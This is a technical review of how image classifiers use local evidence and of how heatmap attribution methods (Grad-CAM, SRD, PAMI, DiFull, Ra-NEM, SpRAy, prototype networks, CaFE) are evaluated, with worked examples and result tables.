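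People chose the shape's category in 95.9% of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture. The figure was 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. These percentages leave out a substantial fraction of answers that matched neither. The result became the standard evidence that such networks are biased towards texture. It also fitted well with BagNet, since texture is the same wherever one samples it and a sum over small patches can capture it.

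*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) raises several objections to the design. The texture cue also carried colour and pieces of outline. It covered the background as well as the object, which gives it an advantage in any network that averages over positions. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have drawn their attention to shape. More fundamentally, a preference between two conflicting cues does not necessarily measure how much a classifier depends on either one in a normal photograph.

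They therefore suppressed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They disrupted global shape by cutting each image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the tiles, and local shape by doing the same with a 6 × 6 grid. They reduced texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges, and removed colour by converting the images to greyscale. The test had 20 human participants and used 800 images in 16 categories. The table gives accuracy as a share of accuracy on the original images.

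| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| ViT | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP ViT | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

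Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape and have no inherent texture bias. CLIP, a vision transformer trained on images with captions, came closest to the human results.

The four columns represent tests of different severity. By the researchers' measures, the bilateral filter left about 52% of the texture in an image, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape. This difference may explain part of the gap between 80% and 28%. The researchers also chose most of the images because a ResNet-50 classified them with high confidence, and they acknowledge that the seams between shuffled tiles can themselves disturb a network.

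The dispute is partly about what "texture" means. Geirhos and colleagues count a picture filled with many bottles as a bottle texture, although each bottle has a shape. For Burgert and colleagues, texture means fine surface detail and repetitive patterns, and the outline of a small part is local shape. Both would call a network local if it depends on structures a few dozen pixels wide, and this locality is what matters for whether it behaves like a sum over patches.

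In the 6 × 6 grid, tiles are about 37 pixels wide, so only about 2% of all 33-pixel windows lie entirely inside one tile. Even an exact sum over 33-pixel patches could lose most of its accuracy under this shuffling, so the fall to 28% is not evidence that ResNet-50 combines distant parts. In the 3 × 3 grid, tiles are about 75 pixels wide. Shuffling them destroys the layout of the object, yet the basic ResNet-50 keeps 83% of its accuracy and the modern one 94%. Most of the evidence for these images must therefore be available within tiles of that size.

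People also kept 97% of their accuracy with these tiles, although they can perceive the layout of an object. High accuracy on shuffled images means that local evidence is enough for the task, but a classifier may still use the layout when it is available.

### What networks can learn and what ImageNet rewards

Geirhos and colleagues changed the training data to distinguish what a network can learn from what it usually learns. They redrew every ImageNet image in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the class. They then trained an ordinary ResNet-50 and several BagNets on either the original or the stylised images, and measured top-five accuracy.

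| | Trained and tested on ImageNet | Trained and tested on stylised images | Trained on ImageNet, tested on stylised images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9% | 79.0% | 16.4% |
| BagNet-33 | 86.4% | 48.9% | 4.2% |
| BagNet-17 | 80.3% | 29.3% | 2.5% |
| BagNet-9 | 70.0% | 10.0% | 1.4% |

Restricting a network to 33-pixel patches lowers accuracy by 6.5 percentage points on ImageNet and by 30.1 points on the stylised images. ResNet-50 can therefore learn to use larger structures when small ones are unreliable. After ordinary ImageNet training, the same architecture reaches only 16.4% accuracy on the stylised images, so it evidently still relies on the original textures. Training on the stylised images also raised its share of shape choices in the conflict test from 22% to 81%.

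The masking tests by Brendel and Bethge thus describe how particular networks solved ImageNet and are not evidence of a limit on convolutional networks. The shuffling experiments on drawings test what networks can learn, because that dataset offers little texture to rely on. On ImageNet, small features are enough to identify most classes, so a network gains little from learning how they fit together. Farahat and colleagues also point to gradient-based training's general tendency to settle on the simplest features that solve the task.

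The training method matters as well as the data. Modern training raised the share of accuracy that ResNet-50 kept after the 6 × 6 shuffle from 28% to 62%, with no change in architecture. Some of this gain may come from familiarity, since modern training often includes images with missing or rearranged pieces. A network can also use larger structures without losing ordinary accuracy. When Geirhos and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on both kinds of images and then fine-tuned it on ImageNet, it reached 93.3% accuracy there, compared with 92.9% for the standard version.

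The features a network relies on vary with the kind of image. Burgert and colleagues used the same basic procedure to train ResNet-50 from scratch on five medical datasets and five sets of aerial or satellite images. The medical networks differed most from networks for everyday photographs in their response to removing colour, except on chest X-rays, which have no colour. Reducing texture hurt the networks for aerial and satellite images most. Shuffling tiles harmed both groups less than it harmed networks for everyday photographs, which is consistent with patch-based classifiers losing little performance on several medical tasks.

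## Reading heatmaps when the receptive field is large

People also use heatmaps to explain classifiers that are not sums over patches. Two widely used kinds, class activation maps and Grad-CAM, start from an exact sum over positions in the last feature map in networks such as ResNet-50, but the finished picture shows the terms of that sum as regions of the photograph.

### From the last feature map to a picture

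Zhou and colleagues' class activation map shows a class's score at each of the 49 positions in ResNet-50's 7 × 7 grid. The average of these scores, plus a constant, is the class's logit. Each score is the sum of the 2,048 numbers *f<sub>k</sub>*(*p*) at that position, each multiplied by the class's weight *w<sub>c,k</sub>*. Bilinear interpolation, which blends smoothly between neighbouring grid values, then enlarges the grid to 224 × 224 pixels, so each position covers a square about 32 pixels wide.

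The method requires average pooling followed by a linear classifier. Grad-CAM also works for other networks because it computes the weights from derivatives. It averages the derivative of the logit with respect to each channel over all *N* positions, uses the result as that channel's weight, and sets negative totals to zero:

$$\alpha_{c,k} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_p \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial f_k(p)}, \qquad G_c(p) = \max\Big(\sum_k \alpha_{c,k}\, f_k(p),\, 0\Big).$$

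In ResNet-50, the derivative is *w<sub>c,k</sub>*/*N* at every position, so Grad-CAM produces the class activation map divided by 49, with negative values set to zero. Removing the negative values means the map no longer sums to the logit. For example, if four positions have scores of 3, −3, 2 and 2, the logit is their average, 1, but setting the negative score to zero raises the average to 1.75. The map is also commonly divided by its maximum, which removes its scale, so a weak prediction can look as bright as a strong one.

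Grad-CAM averages each channel's derivatives over all positions, which can put evidence in the wrong place when the network treats positions differently. Suppose a channel has the value 6 at two positions and the logit equals its value at the left-hand one. The derivatives are 1 and 0 and their average is ½, so Grad-CAM gives each position 3. The map adds up to the logit, but half of it is assigned to the right-hand position, which has no effect on the logit. HiResCAM, a variant that multiplies each value by the derivative at its own position, gives 6 and 0.

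### The pixels behind a position

A viewer of the enlarged map will assume that each position's score comes from the pixels beneath it. Zhang and Günther (2026), in *FAME*, tested this assumption by finding out which pixels have to change for the feature vector at one position to vanish. They take the sum of the vector's absolute values as a loss *L* and change the image *x* in 500 small steps,

$$x \leftarrow x - \eta\,\frac{\nabla_x L}{\max|\nabla_x L|}, \qquad \eta = \frac{1}{255}.$$

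The absolute difference between the final and the original image, in greyscale and slightly blurred, is the map for that position.

On a photograph of a bear, some positions in the last feature map of a ResNet101 depended mainly on a small part, such as the head or an ear, while others depended on much of the body and the background. In face recognition networks, the regions also shifted with network depth. Positions in the top row of IResNet34's last feature map depended on roughly the matching areas of the image, but in the deeper IResNet50 and IResNet101 they depended on the middle of the face. An enlarged heatmap would show this evidence from the middle of the face at the top of the picture. The shift may occur because these networks give every position in the last feature map its own weights instead of pooling the map. A position over the background is of little use for identifying a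 person unless it draws on the face.

Zhang and Günther conclude that class activation maps are unreliable for deeper networks. They show pictures for only a few images and don't measure how far or how often the regions shift. The procedure may also exaggerate the regions, because five hundred steps are enough to turn a black pixel white, and it may be easier to deactivate a unit by adding a suppressing pattern elsewhere than by erasing what activated it. Still, the pictures show differences within single images that an averaged plot of the effective receptive field (ERF) would hide.

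### Splitting each feature vector into shares

The pixels beneath a position may be the wrong ones to highlight. In *Respect the Model*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2024) look for the right ones with Sharing Ratio Decomposition (SRD), which traces every feature vector back through the layers.

Just before a ReLU, the vector *v<sub>j</sub>* at position *j* is a sum of contributions *v̂<sub>i→j</sub>* from positions in the layer below. Each contribution is the vector at position *i* multiplied by the kernel weights that connect the two positions, plus part of the bias. The bias is divided in proportion to the lengths of the lower vectors. The sharing ratio is

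$$\mu_{i\to j} = \frac{\hat v_{i\to j}\cdot v_j}{\|v_j\|^2}.$$

The ratio is large if the contribution is long and points in the same direction as the total. If *v<sub>j</sub>* = (3, 4) is the sum of (6, 4) and (−3, 0), the ratios are 34/25 = 1.36 and −9/25 = −0.36. The ratios always add up to 1 because the contributions add up to *v<sub>j</sub>*.

To trace the shares to pixels, SRD starts with a map for each pixel that is 1 at that pixel and 0 elsewhere. The map for any later vector is the weighted sum of the maps below it:

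$$\mathrm{ERF}(v_j) = \sum_i \mu_{i\to j}\,\mathrm{ERF}(v_i).$$

Each map therefore also sums to 1. Kim, Han and Kwak (2026), in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, call such a map an instance-specific ERF. It describes a single image using the contributions themselves, whereas the usual ERF averages gradients, which measure the effects of small changes, over many inputs. For vision transformers, Kim and colleagues compute it with a form of layer-wise relevance propagation adapted to attention.

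SRD also counts contributions to units that the ReLU then sets to zero. Suppose the vector (1, −3) is the sum of (1, 0) from the left position and (0, −3) from the right. The left position gets a share of 0.1 and the right one 0.9. The ReLU outputs (1, 0), as it would without the right position's contribution.

Han and colleagues defend this choice with an experiment. For each image, they recorded which ReLUs were on and which values max pooling selected, then kept these fixed and ran the network again on an input of zeros. ResNet50 still chose the right class for 56.9% of ImageNet images, compared with 74.4% normally. For VGG16 the figures were 57.5% and 69.8%. With a fixed pattern and a zero input, a piecewise-linear network outputs only the constant *b*(*x*) of its linear region, so that constant alone often identifies the class. The on/off pattern therefore carries a lot of information,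 but the share of 0.9 in the example still doesn't measure the right position's effect.

To explain a class score, SRD adds up the maps for all positions *i* in the last layer, each with the weight

$$\max\Big(\Phi_i^c - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Phi_i^k,\; 0\Big),$$

where *Φ<sub>i</sub><sup>c</sup>* is the position's Grad-CAM score for class *c*, including negative values, and *K* is the number of classes. With the plain scores as weights, the final map for ResNet50 would add up to the logit minus its constant, because each position's map adds up to 1. Subtracting the average over classes does no harm, since it lowers every logit by the same amount and leaves the probabilities unchanged. Setting negative weights to zero, however, removes the evidence against the class, so the map no longer adds up to the logit or to any difference between logits. Kim and colleagues keep this step and describe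 the result as a map of positive evidence.

Han and colleagues compared SRD with other methods on 752 ImageNet images. To measure fidelity, they set 200 random pixels at a time to zero and correlated the fall in the logit with the sum of those pixels' attributions. To measure stability, they added random noise to the image and recorded the largest change in the map relative to the noise, so lower numbers are better. LayerCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM that weights each position separately.

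| Method and map size | VGG16 fidelity | VGG16 stability | ResNet50 fidelity | ResNet50 stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRD, 7 × 7 | 0.179 | 0.595 | 0.130 | 0.600 |
| SRD, 28 × 28 | 0.206 | 0.406 | 0.142 | 0.375 |
| SRD, 224 × 224 | 0.069 | 0.099 | 0.082 | 0.104 |
| LayerCAM, 28 × 28 | 0.199 | 0.423 | 0.135 | 0.486 |
| Grad-CAM, 7 × 7 | 0.175 | 0.583 | 0.128 | 0.757 |
| Integrated gradients, 224 × 224 | −0.017 | 0.175 | −0.016 | 0.171 |

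A version of SRD has the best score in every column, but no single version is best in all of them. The version that traces shares down to single pixels is very stable, but it predicts the effect of removing pixels less well than Grad-CAM. All the correlations are weak. The three SRD rows show that stability depends heavily on map size, so a fair comparison needs maps of the same size.

Han and colleagues ran a harder robustness test, using VGG16 and 100 pairs of images. They changed each image by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels, so that its heatmap would resemble that of the other image while the logits stayed nearly the same. SRD's maps kept more of their original structure than those of the five gradient-based and propagation-based methods tested. However, Han and colleagues set all the weights in the final step to 1 for this test, so the result applies to how SRD traces shares, not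 to the class-specific maps that people would look at.

### Showing the model one part at a time

*PAMI* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) needs only the network's outputs, whereas SRD and Grad-CAM need access to its internal values. The method keeps one part of the image, blurs everything else, and records the probability of the class the model predicted for the whole image. *PAMI* justifies this partly by the finding that units in convolutional networks have smaller receptive fields than expected, which suggests that the networks mostly collect local evidence.

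One version moves a circular window with a radius of 40 pixels across the image in steps of 6 pixels, and gives each pixel the average probability over the windows that contain it. The other cuts the image into superpixels with four segmentation algorithms, averages the resulting maps, then segments the averaged map and repeats the process.

The older occlusion method does the opposite, hiding one part and keeping the rest. Occlusion and PAMI would agree for a sum, but they differ when parts interact. For max(*x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub>) at (1, 1), hiding either input leaves the output at 1, so occlusion gives each input a score of 0 and PAMI gives each a score of 1. For *x*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> at the same point, hiding either input lowers the output to 0, so the scores are reversed. PAMI therefore detects evidence that occlusion misses because another part could replace it, but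 it misses evidence that counts only in combination. PAMI's values are also probabilities for separate, mostly blurred images, so they don't add up to the original output.

Shi and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet with a VGG19. The pointing score measures how often the heatmap's brightest point falls on the object. To compute the insertion score, they start from a blurred image, restore its pixels in order from brightest to darkest in the heatmap, and average the class probability over the steps. RISE, which also needs only the model's outputs, averages many random masks, each weighted by the model's response to the masked image.

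| Method | Pointing | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| PAMI, superpixels | 92.3% | 0.597 |
| PAMI, sliding window | 89.2% | 0.557 |
| Grad-CAM | 93.2% | 0.515 |
| RISE | 91.6% | 0.546 |
| Occlusion | 84.5% | 0.574 |
| Always the centre of the image | 82.0% | – |

The pointing test is lenient because the centre of the image is usually on the object, so Grad-CAM's high score doesn't conflict with the shifted regions that Zhang and Günther found. PAMI leads in insertion partly because its maps are themselves made from the model's response to sharp regions in blurred images.

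### Inputs that cannot have mattered

Pointing scores rely on the assumption that the classifier used the object, which may be false. In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele test attribution methods without this assumption by building networks in which part of the image cannot influence the output.

An existing test arranges four images of different classes in a 2 × 2 montage. A heatmap's score is the share of its positive attribution that falls in the cell with the class it explains. A perfect map scores 1 and a uniform one scores 0.25. In an ordinary network, though, the whole montage can affect every logit. If two cells contain dogs of different breeds, features of one dog may raise the logit for the other's breed, so a map that marks both dogs could be correct.

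In the DiFull test, each of the four images in the grid passes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own pooling and classifier. The output for the top-left cell has no connection to the other three cells, so any attribution to them is wrong. The bottom-right cell contains another image of the same class as the top-left one, which exposes methods that highlight whatever looks typical of the class.

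Rao and colleagues evaluated 2,000 attributions per method on VGG11 and ResNet18, using images that the networks classified with at least 99% confidence. They applied every method at the input pixels, a middle layer and the last convolutional layer. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023) extended the tests to VGG19, ResNet152 and other networks, with similar results.

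| Method | DiFull | Ordinary montage, input pixels | Ordinary montage, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × Input, integrated gradients | Nearly perfect at every layer | Hardly better than chance | Good |
| Grad-CAM | Marks both copies of the class at the last layer, poor at earlier layers | Worse than chance | Good |
| Occlusion | Good, slightly worse at later layers | Good for about half the montages | Considerably better |
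| RISE | Inconsistent | Good for about half the montages | Still poor for about half |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation, best settings | Nearly perfect at every layer | Good | Good |

When applied at the last layer, Gradient × Input and integrated gradients did about as well as Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM's usual advantage therefore comes largely from being applied at that layer, where it explains only the final step of the computation and not how the convolutional layers produced the features.

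Grad-CAM fails DiFull for the same reason as in the example with two positions. The derivatives in the disconnected cells are zero, but Grad-CAM averages derivatives over all positions, so the features in those cells get the same weights as those in the top-left cell. In an unmodified ResNet, the derivatives are equal at all positions of the last layer, so averaging loses nothing. The failure is therefore a reason to distrust Grad-CAM on networks that treat positions differently, such as the face networks that Zhang and Günther studied, but not to distrust every Grad-CAM map.

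A good DiFull score is weak evidence in favour of a method. The gradient for a disconnected pixel is zero, so Gradient × Input passes automatically, and the test doesn't check where the attribution falls within the correct cell. Rao and colleagues therefore call passing the test necessary but not sufficient. They also found that layer-wise relevance propagation does well only with rules that favour positive contributions. Rewriting a network in an equivalent form can also make this method give high attributions to pixels that have no influence.

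In a third test, DiPart, each cell has its own pooling and classifier, but the convolutions run across the whole montage, so units near a border can respond to the neighbouring image. The scores were nearly the same as for DiFull, as one would expect if effective receptive fields are much smaller than theoretical ones.

Blurring the pixel-level maps gave further evidence of this kind. Gradient × Input values add up to a unit's output, apart from the biases. If most of the influence comes from a small area, a blur of about that width should therefore recover a local summary. With a wide blur, integrated gradients at the pixels of VGG11 located the correct cell better than Grad-CAM at the last layer, and the rank correlation between the two methods' scores on the same montages rose from 0.34 to 0.80. Blurring Gradient × Input helped only in networks without batch normalisation. Rao and colleagues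 suggest that batch normalisation moves much of the evidence into the biases, which Gradient × Input leaves out.

### Insertion and deletion scores

DiFull requires a modified network, so researchers more often test heatmaps by changing the image. They remove pixels, starting with the highest-ranked, and plot the class probability as a deletion curve, which should fall quickly if the map is good. Adding pixels in the same order gives an insertion curve, which should rise quickly. The score is the area under the curve.

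Rao and colleagues point out that a blacked-out patch can still affect the network through its shape and position, whereas DiFull removes the patch's connection to the output. Scores based on removing or inserting pixels also depend only on the order in which the map ranks them. If three parts add 5, 3 and 2 to the output, inserting them in that order gives outputs of 5, 8 and 10. A map that assigns them 100, 1 and 0 produces the same curve as one with the correct values, so a high score is not evidence that the attributions add up to the output.

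Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, optimise these curves directly. They leave the classifier unchanged and train a second network to score each pixel from the classifier's internal features. At each training step, they add random noise to the scores, keep the *k* highest-scoring pixels for a random *k*, and replace the rest with black, a blurred version or noise. The second network learns to keep the probability of the predicted class high. Averaged over many values of *k*, this probability approximates the area under the insertion curve, so training doesn't require computing the whole curve.

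They trained this method, Ra-NEM, on 10,000 images for each of four classifiers and tested it on another 1,000. Its average score, the insertion area minus the deletion area, was 0.494, compared with 0.422 for RISE and 0.374 for integrated gradients. It was also about 3,000 times as fast as RISE. It came first for ResNet50, ConvNeXt and a vision transformer, but only fifth for VGG16, where RISE scored 0.139 higher. Møller and colleagues suggest that the method sometimes picks the wrong area because it predicts the map in a single pass, without testing changes to the image.

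Ra-NEM's lead is expected, since its training rewards the quantity the test measures and uses the same kinds of replacement. The size of the lead also depends on the replacement. On ConvNeXt, Ra-NEM scored 0.466 and RISE 0.267 when the test replaced pixels with black, but 0.261 and 0.198 when it used a blur, though the order of the methods stayed the same. These scores measure how a classifier responds to a particular kind of damaged image, which may differ from how it classified the intact one.

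Even a perfect optimiser can't always produce a ranking that is best for every number of pixels, because such a ranking exists only if the best set of *n* + 1 pixels always contains the best set of *n*. Møller and colleagues call this assumption arguably unrealistic for many models. For example, let the output be *x*<sub>1</sub> + 3*x*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>3</sub>, with all three inputs at 1 and a baseline of 0. The best single input is *x*<sub>1</sub>, but the best pair is *x*<sub>2</sub> and *x*<sub>3</sub>. Inserting *x*<sub>1</sub> first gives outputs of 1, 1 and 4, while inserting it last gives 0, 3 and 4, which has a larger area under the curve. The ranking with the highest insertion score therefore puts *x*<sub>1</sub> last, even though it is the only input that has an effect on its own. This conflict cannot arise when the output is a sum over separate patches, because the best set then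 grows by one patch at a time.

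## From single images to a summary of how a class is recognised

A heatmap explains a classifier's decision about one image. To learn how the classifier recognises a class, such as tench (a large fish), we have to combine the heatmaps of many photographs.

### Averaging patch scores

If a network's class score is an average of patch scores, the explanations combine exactly. Over *M* images with *N* patches each, the mean logit is the mean of all *MN* patch scores plus the class constant. The patches can then be sorted into groups, by appearance or in any other way:

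$$\bar S_c = b_c + \frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{p} s_c(x_{m,p}) = b_c + \sum_g \pi_g\,\bar s_g,$$

where *π<sub>g</sub>* is the share of all patches that belong to group *g* and *s̄<sub>g</sub>* is the group's mean score.

A group's contribution therefore depends on both how common its patches are and how high they score. Suppose that 2% of the patches in tench photographs show fingers and score 40 on average, 20% show scales and score 10, and the other 78% score −0.5. The three groups contribute 0.8, 2 and −0.39 to the mean logit. Ranking the patches by score puts the fingers first, but the scales contribute more than twice as much.

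Applying the same formula to the differences between two classes' patch scores explains why the classifier prefers one class to the other. Complete attributions for ordinary networks also add up when averaged, but in these networks identical patches from two photographs can contribute differently.

### BagNet's highest-scoring patches

For each of several ImageNet classes, Brendel and Bethge searched all validation images for the patches that BagNet scored highest for that class. They showed the top seven patches from images of the class and the top seven from images of other classes, where a high score can cause a misclassification.

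Tench patches often showed fingers in front of a greenish background, because people tend to hold the fish up like a trophy. The same fingers would raise the tench score just as much in a photograph without a fish. Text on covers raised the book jacket score, but so did text on T-shirts and websites. Typewriter keys counted as evidence for handheld computers, and stork beaks counted as evidence for flamingos. The patches for grooms showed the transition from suit to neck, which appears in many other classes.

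Such lists predict errors. One photograph of a miniskirt contains prominent letters, and BagNet-33 labelled it a book jacket. VGG-16 also misclassified the photograph, although it does not compute its scores by summing over small patches. However, Brendel and Bethge chose their examples from images that both networks misclassified, so the examples do not show how often the lists predict the errors of ordinary networks.

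The top seven patches are also a tiny sample of the 28,800 that BagNet-33 scores for each class, 576 in each of ImageNet's 50 validation images. Since the model's decisions seem to depend mainly on how many patches favour a class, the highest-scoring patches may not be representative.

### Two strategies behind one average

An average can also hide differences between images. The table shows two invented classifiers, each with its own four photographs of horses. It lists how much the horse and a photographer's tag in the corner each contribute to the logit for "horse".

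| Photograph | Classifier 1, horse | Classifier 1, tag | Classifier 2, horse | Classifier 2, tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 6 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Mean | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Every photograph has a logit of 6, and the mean contributions are the same for both classifiers. Suppose the strongest rival class always has a logit of 2. If we remove the tags, classifier 1's logit drops to 0 on photographs 3 and 4, so it gets both wrong. Classifier 2's logit drops to 3 on all four photographs, so it still gets them right. This difference is visible in the contributions for each photograph but not in the means.

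### Clustering heatmaps

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) found a real classifier that resembled the first one. It was a Fisher vector model, a relative of the bag-of-words classifiers, trained on PASCAL VOC 2007 photographs. Its average precision for horses was 80.5%, close to a deep network's 81.6%. But for some photographs, layer-wise relevance propagation assigned most of the evidence to a copyright tag in the lower left corner.

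About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, which nobody had noticed when the benchmark was set up. When Lapuschkin and colleagues edited the tag out of a horse photograph, the model no longer recognised the horse. When they added it to a picture of a sports car, the model classified the picture as a horse. They call such a model a Clever Hans predictor, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions. Removing the tag barely affected the deep network.

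Finding the tag this way meant looking through individual heatmaps. To reduce that work, Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy. It computes a heatmap for every image of a class, shrinks the maps to one small size and groups similar ones by spectral clustering. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe a common version, in which the similarity of two heatmaps *h<sub>i</sub>* and *h<sub>j</sub>* is

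$$s_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\|h_i-h_j\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

Let *S* be the matrix of these similarities and *D* the diagonal matrix of its row sums. The method computes the eigenvalues of *L* = *I* − *D*<sup>−1</sup>*S*. Each well-separated cluster produces one eigenvalue close to zero, so a large jump after the *k*-th eigenvalue indicates *k* clusters.

The two invented classifiers show how this works if we treat each pair of contributions as a heatmap. With *σ* = 2 and each map's similarity to itself set to zero, the eigenvalues for classifier 1 are about 0, 0.0005, 2 and 2. The jump after the second eigenvalue indicates two strategies. For classifier 2, the eigenvalues are 0, 1.33, 1.33 and 1.33, and the jump after the first indicates one strategy.

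SpRAy found four clusters for the horse photographs. In one, the evidence lay on the horse and rider, and in another on hurdles and other surroundings of equestrian sport. In the other two it lay on the tag, with portrait photographs in one cluster and landscape photographs in the other. The tag probably formed two clusters because resizing the maps to one shape moved it to a different place in each format. A cluster is therefore a group of maps with evidence in similar positions, and a person still has to work out what it means.

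SpRAy also exposed a flaw in the deep network that people had missed when inspecting its heatmaps by eye. The training procedure had made photographs square by repeating their border pixels. In photographs of aeroplanes this usually produced plain blue strips, which the network had learned to treat as evidence of an aeroplane. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

Plain averages of the heatmaps were less informative. The Fisher vector model's average map for horses highlighted the bottom left corner, because the tag is always in roughly the same place, but it could not show that the tag determined the classification of some photographs and was absent from most. For ships, the average map highlighted the centre of the image, although the deep network relied on the wheelhouse in one photograph and on the sails or the bow in others.

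### After spectral relevance analysis

*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) extended SpRAy to larger datasets. It ranks classes by how cleanly their clusters separate, so people know which classes to inspect first.

Delzer and Bender tested whether SpRAy can help correct a classifier. In a simple demonstration, they coloured half of the handwritten zeros in a dataset red and left all other digits white. The heatmaps for the zeros formed two clusters, one for zeros recognised by colour and one for zeros recognised by shape. Such clusters can supply the labels that many correction methods need. One of these methods finds the direction in feature space that separates images with a cue such as colour from images without it, and sets every image to the same value along that direction.

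SpRAy worked less well when clusters were small or cues were complex. In most of the datasets, the rarest combination of cue and class had only 8 of the 800 training images, so the most important cluster was tiny. When a classifier for blond hair could use a person's gender as a shortcut, the heatmaps did not separate clearly, since gender shows in many small features. The most consistently effective correction method did not need clusters. It alters images until the classifier changes its answer, has a person or a trusted model check whether the class has really changed, and adds the misleading cases to the training data.

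Two cues that occupy the same pixels, such as a texture and a tint, are hard to separate in any pixel heatmap. Delzer and Bender point out that one can instead cluster attributions to the channels of a deeper layer, where each cue may have its own channels.

### Prototypes with a known size

A network can also learn its own summary of a class during training. ProtoPNet, the first network of this kind, learns a few feature vectors for each class, called prototypes, and compares each one with every position of the last feature map. If *d* is the squared distance between a prototype and the feature vector at a position, their similarity is

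$$\log\frac{d+1}{d+\varepsilon}.$$

With *ε* = 0.0001, the similarity is 9.2 for identical vectors, 0.69 for *d* = 1 and 0.11 for *d* = 9. The highest similarity anywhere in the image becomes the prototype's score, and the class logit is a weighted sum of these scores. ProtoPNet also replaces each prototype with the closest feature vector from a training image. It can then display part of that image as an example of what the new image is supposed to contain.

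*This actually looks like that* tested this claim on scans of the retina with and without drusen, the fatty deposits that can indicate macular degeneration. ProtoPNet's prototypes covered almost the entire retina. The scans were 496 pixels wide, and the receptive field of ProtoPNet's ResNet-50 was 427. This is less than the usual 483 because some versions of ResNet-50 have their strides in the 3 × 3 convolutions. The effective receptive field is probably narrower, but ProtoPNet's display doesn't show which part of the region mattered.

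ProtoPNet's standard display has a different problem. It draws the smallest box around the top 5% of similarity values, regardless of the receptive field, so if similar spots occur in several places, the box stretches across all of them. On these scans it covered the whole retina even for a network with small receptive fields.

That network, Proto-BagNet, replaces the ResNet-50 with a BagNet, so each prototype corresponds to a patch of exactly 33 × 33 pixels. It has five prototypes per class, and each counts only towards its own class. A prototype's score is the mean of its five highest similarities, because drusen often occur in several places. Additional training penalties discourage duplicate prototypes and similarity spread over the whole image. The table compares the networks on 498 test scans, and its error counts are calculated from the reported accuracies.

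| Network | Accuracy | Errors | Drusen scans missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 99.8% | 1 | 0.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 99.4% | 3 | 0.8% |
| Dense BagNet (no prototypes) | 98.8% | 6 | 2.4% |
| Proto-BagNet | 96.8% | 16 | 6.0% |

Proto-BagNet made more than twice as many errors as the dense BagNet, although *This actually looks like that* describes the results as comparable. Both models use small patches, so most of the drop in accuracy seems to come from the prototypes and the penalties.

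The prototypes were easy to interpret. An ophthalmologist could describe each of the five disease prototypes without seeing its surroundings, for example as "soft drusen". On 40 scans marked by experts, 84% of the patches that best matched these prototypes contained drusen. Masking the best-matching patches in scans with drusen lowered the predicted probability of disease by 0.42 on average.

However, these patches do not affect the score independently. If a prototype's six highest similarities are 5, 4, 4, 3, 3 and 3, its score is the mean of the first five, 3.8. The best patch contributes 1 to this score, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.4, because the sixth patch then enters the mean. Brendel and Bethge also caution that two images with similar feature vectors may have nothing in common that a person would recognise. A prototype is therefore an example of what the network responds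 to, and people have to guess the rule behind it.

### Labelling features by their causes

In a vision transformer, the response at a position isn't tied to a fixed patch of the image, so even a small crop around a strong response can be misleading. This is a problem when interpreting sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rebuild another network's internal vectors from a longer list of numbers, called features, nearly all of which are zero for any given input. Researchers usually label a feature by looking at the image patches where its value is highest, but the evidence for the feature may lie elsewhere in the image.

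Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, label a feature by the pixels that drive it. Their method, CaFE, treats the feature's value as the output to explain and attributes it to patches of the input image. The resulting map is the feature's effective receptive field for that image. They applied CaFE to a CLIP vision transformer, with a separate sparse autoencoder for each layer.

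Han and colleagues describe a feature that had its highest value on a patch of empty floor, while the attribution highlighted spilled pills elsewhere in the image. They named it "Despair" and report that it responds only when the pills appear together with a frowning face. Kim and colleagues, who continued this work under the name CAFE, describe a feature that responded at seemingly arbitrary positions. They labelled it "Three" because the attributions highlighted three round objects in one image, two dogs and a person in another, and the digit 3 on a ball in a third.

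The method also works for the class token, a vector that summarises the whole image and has no position in it. For one feature of this token, the attributions covered green areas throughout the scene.

Both studies tested the maps by insertion, adding patches to a blank image and tracking the feature's value. Adding patches in order of attribution generally restored the value faster than adding them in order of the feature's own value at each patch. The version of layer-wise relevance propagation for attention gave the best order. The comparison gives attribution an advantage, since a feature's value at a patch is not meant to measure that patch's influence on other positions.

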